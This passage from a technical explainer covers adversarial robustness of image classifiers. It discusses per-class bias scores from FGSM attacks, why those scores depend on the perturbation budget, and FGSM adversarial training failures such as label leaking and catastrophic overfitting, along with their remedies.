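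With the full data, more noise made correct answers less likely for AML but not for ALL. With equal class sizes, the networks seemed unbiased at low noise, but the bias reversed at higher noise: the probability of a correct answer fell for ALL and stayed near 1 for AML. An analyst who tested only low noise would have concluded that equal class sizes removed the bias.

In another experiment, which the same group used to motivate UnbiasedNets, AML remained the weaker class after similar deletions. A probability averages over all the noise, so it can rank classes differently from a search for individual misclassifications. The equalised training sets also had only 22 patients, so which patients were deleted may have affected the results.

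### The FGSM run on MNIST

The UnbiasedNets researchers used FGSM for images. They trained LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST training images and reached a test accuracy of 98.78%. They then used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to run FGSM once over all 10,000 test images and recorded the perturbations. B_R was 0.84, although the ten digits are almost equally common in the test set.

There is no score after rebalancing because UnbiasedNets could not generate realistic new images. Images of the same digit vary so much that the range of values for each pixel was too wide.

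The researchers argue that bias tends to grow with the number of classes. Their scores fit this pattern, at 0.22 for two classes, 0.47 for three and 0.84 for ten. But the three networks also differ in their data, type of noise and search method. B_R is also a maximum, so chance differences will tend to make it larger when there are more classes. Three networks aren't enough to separate these effects.

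The published description of the MNIST run doesn't give ε, so anyone repeating it should look for the value in the project's code repository. A tiny ε is unlikely, because a B_R of 0.84 requires at least one digit to have an R of 0.84 or more, which means that the network misclassified at least 46% of that digit's images.

The toolbox's default of 0.3 also seems unlikely if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network had an error rate of 89.4% at ε = 0.25. Near that error rate, a digit with 88% of its images misclassified has an R of 7.3, and one with 90% has an R of 9. That gap of two percentage points would push B_R above 0.84. The ε used was probably smaller, unless LeNet-5's errors were extremely even across the digits.

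The run also covered the 122 test images that the network misclassified without noise. If the counts include these images, they probably had little effect. They average about 12 per digit, and removing 12 of 457 errors from a class of 1,000 lowers R from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Why the score depends on ε

R is the odds of a misclassification, so it rises much faster than the percentage of flipped inputs. It is 1 when half of a class flips, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. When every input flips, R has no finite value. The next table shows what could happen to the three-class example as ε increases. The last column compares the percentage of inputs flipped in class C with the percentage flipped in A and B combined.

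| Flipped out of 100 (A, B, C) | B_R | Gap in percentage flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.03 | 2.5 points |
| 20, 30, 50 | 0.66 | 25 points |
| 90, 93, 97 | 21.2 | 5.5 points |
| 90, 93, 99 | 87.9 | 7.5 points |
| 90, 93, 100 | Undefined | 8.5 points |

Between the second and third rows, the gap in percentages shrinks from 25 points to 5.5, but B_R becomes 32 times as large. Between the third and fourth, two more flipped inputs raise B_R from 21.2 to 87.9. Comparing B_R between networks makes little sense unless they were tested at the same ε, and even then the score is unstable if nearly all the inputs of a class flip.

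Nanda and colleagues use the difference in percentages instead. For a group of inputs P and a budget τ, they calculate the share of correctly classified inputs in P that are more than τ from the decision boundary, then subtract the same share for inputs outside P. The absolute value of this difference is always between 0 and 1. It still depends on the budget, and falls to zero when τ is so small that no inputs flip or so large that they all do.

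To avoid choosing a budget, they also plot the share of inputs that survive each value of τ and compare the areas under the curves. Each area equals the group's average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified inputs as 0. If the average is 0.06 for one group and 0.08 for the others, the first group's score is (0.06 − 0.08)/0.08, or −0.25. But if one group is weaker at small budgets and stronger at large ones, the areas may be equal even though the groups differ at almost every budget.

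Testing the MNIST network at several values of ε would show whether the same digit is always the easiest to flip. If it is, the choice of ε affects that digit's score but not its rank. If the ranking changes with ε, the analyst has to decide which values matter in practice.

### When missed counterexamples look like bias

A sweep doesn't correct for FGSM's misses, which may be more common in some classes than in others. For example, the loss may saturate on images of one digit but not on images of the other digits.

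Suppose 50 of 100 inputs in each of two classes have a counterexample, but FGSM finds 45 in the first class and 25 in the second. The ratios of inputs with a found counterexample to those without are 0.82 and 0.33, so B_R is 0.48 when it should be 0. FGSM can also hide a real bias. If 40 of 100 inputs in one class and 60 of 100 in the other have a counterexample, but FGSM finds 40 in each, B_R is 0 when it should be 0.83.

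Running PGD or AutoAttack on the inputs that FGSM failed to flip would show whether the gap between classes shrinks or grows. An exact solver can settle the ranking even if it leaves some inputs undecided. Suppose each class has 100 inputs. In class A, attacks flip 20 and the solver proves 75 robust. In class C, attacks flip 50 and the solver proves 40 robust. Then 20 to 25 inputs of class A are vulnerable and 50 to 60 of class C are, so class C is weaker.

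Nanda and colleagues tested how often attacks correctly show whether a group is more or less robust than the rest. They divided five image datasets into 151 groups by class or personal attributes and used multinomial logistic regression, for which they could calculate the exact distance to the decision boundary. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, each matched the exact result for 125 groups (83%).

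On five convolutional networks, the two attacks (neither of them FGSM) agreed in 94% of cases. Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can be wrong in the same way.

In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues ran a complete solver over a range of noise levels to measure how much noise three MNIST networks tolerate. They used 100 test images and 100 training images per digit and measured tolerance to within 0.002. About 2% of cases ran out of time or memory. The distribution of tolerances differed significantly between digits, so the attacks FGSM fails to find can't be the only reason for differences between MNIST classes. The distributions for the same digit also differed between networks.

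Their results show how much a ranking can depend on ε. At ε = 0.012, two of the networks had similar accuracy under the worst perturbation, 94.8% and 93.9%. At ε = 0.04, the first had fallen to 40.4% and the second only to 71.9%. These figures compare whole networks, but a ranking of classes can also change with ε.

### Where differences between classes come from

Nanda and colleagues found evidence that both the data and the network affect which groups are less robust. They trained networks to predict age groups on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Photographs labelled "Black" and those of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust on every network, which suggests that the data was responsible. Results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks. Networks already trained on ImageNet showed bias after one pass through UTKFace, while a network trained from scratch showed almost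 none, so some of the bias probably came from the earlier training. Nanda and colleagues also stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task.

A network trained to resist attacks can still be much more accurate under attack on some classes than on others. According to *GF-Score* (2026), Philipp Benz and colleagues first documented this, with gaps of more than 30 percentage points between classes. *FERD* (2025) also describes some classes becoming highly robust while others remain vulnerable. Average accuracy under attack can therefore rise while the weakest class benefits very little.

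*GF-Score* measures these differences with certified scores for each class, without running attacks, which can miss counterexamples. However, a certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness, and that limit may be closer to the true value for some classes than for others. Nanda and colleagues used certificates from randomised smoothing, a method that averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an input. These certificates matched the exact calculation on the direction of the bias in only 101 of the 151 cases. Part of the disagreement may arise because the certificates apply to the averaged network, not the original one.

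How easily an input flips can depend as much on the wrong label as on the original class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes Balance Adversarial Training, a method that treats two problems separately: some classes are easier to attack, and some wrong labels are more common results of an attack. Bosman and colleagues measured the second effect on images of a 9, using a solver to find how much noise it would take for the network to classify them as each other digit. The distributions of these amounts differed significantly for most of the digits.

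An FGSM collection also records the wrong label for each flipped input, so an analyst can count how often each class is mistaken for each of the others. These counts show which label the FGSM step reached, but a smaller perturbation may be enough to reach a different wrong label. To compare how small a perturbation each label needs, the analyst has to run a targeted attack or a solver for each one.

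## Training on FGSM perturbations

Adversarial training is meant to remove counterexamples by training the network on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. FGSM makes this practical because it adds only one gradient calculation per input. But a network can learn to resist FGSM's single step while remaining vulnerable to other perturbations of the same size.

### Why old perturbations stop working

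In the earlier four-feature example, the FGSM perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) flipped the answer of a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2). Suppose training changes the weights to (2, 2, −1, −2), which gives the unaltered input a score of 0.6. The old perturbation lowers this only to 0.5, so it no longer flips the answer. A new FGSM step gives (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the answer again, so the classifier is still vulnerable, but in a different direction.

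Any weight update can change the gradient in this way, so adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch. Ordinary training needs one backward pass per batch, FGSM training needs two (one for the perturbation and one for the weights), and seven-step PGD training needs eight. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 25 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 105 seconds for seven-step PGD training. PGD training therefore took 4.2 times as long, close to the expected ratio of four.

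### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the unaltered input and the loss on the FGSM input:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

For the original four-feature classifier, the loss is 0.403 on the original input and 0.744 on the perturbed one, so the objective, their average, is 0.574. Training can reduce the second loss by raising the score or by shrinking the weights, since the FGSM step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. The sign function is flat except at zero, so the weight update doesn't account for how changing the weights will change the next perturbation.

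On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on unaltered test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 and could be chance. A larger network averaged 0.782% error on these images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random perturbations of the same size to check whether any noise would have helped. These networks' error rates under FGSM stayed between 86% and 90%, so the benefit of training on FGSM perturbations depended on their direction. But the FGSM-trained networks were tested with the same one-step attack used in training, and later work found two ways such a test can mislead.

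### Label leaking

Label leaking happens when a network learns to predict the true label from the FGSM perturbation. In the logistic regression example, a network could tell 3s from 7s just by detecting which of the two opposite patterns FGSM had added.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect on Inception v3. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs, but 87.0% of photographs with an FGSM perturbation of 16 brightness levels. Accuracy could not have risen if FGSM had found the worst perturbation for each photograph.

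Higher accuracy on FGSM inputs than on unperturbed ones is therefore a warning sign of label leaking. To confirm the cause, the analyst can repeat the attack without the true label. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the input perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the one perturbed without it. By this definition, the 2014 MNIST network leaked 79 of 10,000 labels at ε = 0.3. Nobody noticed the leak because FGSM caused far more errors than that, so accuracy never rose above the unperturbed level.

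They compared several kinds of training perturbation, using FGSM with the true label as the test:

| Perturbations used in training | Unaltered accuracy | Under FGSM, 2 levels | Under FGSM, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
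| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 72.2% |

Using the predicted label removed the inflated accuracy, but the network was barely more robust than an ordinary one. The predicted label is therefore a good choice for testing but a poor one for training, where steps towards a random or least likely class worked much better.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε for each image. Even with this change and the least likely class as the target, training gave almost no protection against attacks that take many small steps. Under an iterative attack with an ε of 16 pixel levels, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

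### Catastrophic overfitting

The second failure is the collapse under PGD described earlier, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly, after the network has become moderately robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded an example on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

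The collapse happens in stages:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so FGSM finds perturbations almost as damaging as PGD's. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM before the collapse.
2. FGSM always moves the full distance ε, so the network can reduce its training loss by fitting the inputs at that distance and neglecting those in between. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting". One of their collapsed networks, trained at 8/255, resisted FGSM at 6/255 but not at 2/255.
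3. The loss becomes strongly curved, and the FGSM step passes over the misclassified region to an input that the network classifies correctly.
4. The training perturbations are now harmless, so the training loss stays low and gives the network little reason to recover.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

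Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero made the loss nearly as linear as it had been before the collapse. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may share a cause. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* cites recent studies that attribute catastrophic overfitting to label information in one-step perturbations. Both failures can also make accuracy higher on FGSM inputs than on unaltered ones, so they need separate tests. An attack that doesn't use the true label tests for leaking, and PGD tests for catastrophic overfitting.

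### Detecting a collapse during training

Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a small batch of training images during training, stopped when accuracy on the perturbed images dropped sharply, and kept the weights from before the drop. On CIFAR-10, stopping early gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% at the end of plain FGSM training. Accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14% instead of 85.18%, because training ended before the network had finished learning.

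The PGD test needs enough steps. Pan found that a collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of size 2/255, though ten steps easily broke it. Pan identifies a collapse in training logs by three conditions: accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch, it stays below 10% for the next three epochs, and accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

Testing once per epoch can only detect the collapse after it has happened. In Pan's runs, the directions of the training attack and PGD drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches, and then robustness collapsed within about 75 batches. With 128 images per batch, an epoch has about 383 batches, so the whole process can fit within one epoch.

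Teymourian and colleagues propose an earlier warning that takes almost no extra computation. FGSM training already computes an input gradient to create the perturbation and a weight gradient to update the network. Extending the second calculation back to the input also gives the input gradient at the perturbed image. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the two input gradients. It stays high while the loss is nearly linear and falls towards 0 as the loss becomes curved. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

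The trained network still needs a strong test on new images. In one of Pan's runs, PGD accuracy stayed high on the 1,000 validation images even though robustness on the test set had collapsed.

### Random starts and step size

Wong and colleagues' repair was to begin each FGSM step at a random point in the box around the image, then return the result to the box if it had left. This made one-step training work on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but only with a suitable step size:

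| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues confirmed the result on MNIST with an exact solver. They proved 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1 for a small network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy dataset.

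On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts with a step of 1.25ε prevented the collapse in accuracy up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 on the same dataset.

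Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues suggested that training must include perturbations from the whole box, not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training with a multi-step attack doesn't require perturbations from the whole box.

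They argued instead that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter. A random start and a step in opposite directions partly cancel, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping in both runs, training with the 7/255 step and no random start gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% from random starts.

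This can't be the full explanation, because longer perturbations can work too. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) introduce N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to 2ε per feature and then takes an FGSM step of ε. It doesn't clip the result back to the ε box, so some features can move by 3ε. N-FGSM avoided the collapse even at large ε.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that the success of FGSM training depends on whether the network can recover from a collapse. In its experiment, plain FGSM training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust without random starts.

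### Penalising a curved loss

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own repair, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly. It compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point x + r in the box and adds a penalty proportional to

1 − cos(∇x J(θ, x, y), ∇x J(θ, x + r, y))

The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and about 1 when they are perpendicular. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, the average cosine between the gradients had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05. With the penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at ε = 32/255.

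GradAlign made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training, because reducing its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. De Jorge and colleagues matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness with N-FGSM in a third of the training time.

### One-step methods compared with PGD training

Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255. The table gives averages over three runs. LIET (2025) is meant to remove the label information from the perturbations. NuAT (2021) penalises differences between the network's scores on unaltered and perturbed images.

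| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above 0% here because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images, which has the same effect as early stopping.

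The one-step methods use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and may explain part of their apparent advantage over ordinary PGD training. The fair comparison is with the last row, where PGD training also uses weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, LIET and NuAT come within half a percentage point of that network's accuracy in about 40% of the training time, though they are slightly less accurate on unaltered images. The ranking also depends on the attack, since LIET is 0.5 points less accurate than the averaged PGD network under AutoAttack but 1.8 points more accurate under 50-step PGD.

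Pan's 2026 method uses a running average of the weights to undo a collapse. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below the best value so far, it replaces the current weights with their average. Pan's training method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none with it. Mean accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%, level with averaged PGD training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD.

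Pan calculates that the four runs are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The threshold also matters. With a limit of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.94%. The reset can't work for plain FGSM training, because there the average drifts along with the weights.

On harder datasets, one-step methods can outperform PGD training. Pan's method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for averaged PGD training, and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 19.77%. The reset never activated on these datasets, so the gains came from the rest of the method. Pan chose the method's penalty weights separately for each dataset, and the training times don't include that search.

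A method that works on these datasets may still fail on others. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, with fixed settings for each method. N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.90%, while their own method, SORA, reached 35.54%. SORA estimates the curvature of the loss from the previous batch and takes smaller steps when the loss is more curved. On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the largest step, which suggests that CIFAR-10 is too easy to show whether a method adapts well.

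One-step training was about 2.8 times as fast as seven-step PGD training when both used the same modern techniques, mainly a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Wong and colleagues reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in 6.3 minutes with one-step training, while seven-step training took 17.5 minutes. The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but most of that difference came from changes other than the number of steps, including the modern techniques and a different network.

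Both kinds of training reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that this loss grows with the perturbation budget.

### Retraining on a saved collection

Adding old counterexamples to the training data with their correct labels can teach the network to classify those inputs correctly, and it may help against similar perturbations. This differs from the usual form of adversarial training because the perturbations stay the same while the gradient changes. As in the four-feature example, the retrained network may classify every saved counterexample correctly and still have a counterexample in another direction.

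With a fixed collection, the network sees the same altered images in every epoch, so it can memorise them. If the saved perturbations for one class look alike, the network can learn their shared pattern instead of the object, as in label leaking. Including several values of ε reduces the risk of overfitting to one value, but it doesn't add new perturbation directions.

Success on the old collection is weak evidence that retraining helped. As Chabanne and colleagues' sweep showed, saved perturbations can stop working after small changes that aren't meant to make a network robust. A useful test therefore needs a comparison network:

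1. Before retraining, set aside some of the original inputs together with all their saved perturbations. If the collection came from the test set, any inputs used for retraining can no longer measure test accuracy.
2. Retrain one copy of the network with the remaining perturbations and another without them, using the same schedule.
3. Test both copies on the saved perturbations that were set aside, on new FGSM perturbations of the same inputs, and under PGD or AutoAttack.

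If the first copy does better only on the saved perturbations, retraining corrected the old errors but did not make the network more robust to new perturbations. If it also resists new FGSM perturbations but not PGD, it has probably overfitted to the one-step attack. Improvement on all three tests is good evidence of greater robustness, though only an exact solver could prove that no counterexamples remain.

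To protect against new perturbations as well, the analyst should generate new ones for every batch, using either PGD or a one-step method that avoids the collapse. The old collection is still useful as a quick regression test, since checking whether a past error has returned takes only one forward pass per saved input.
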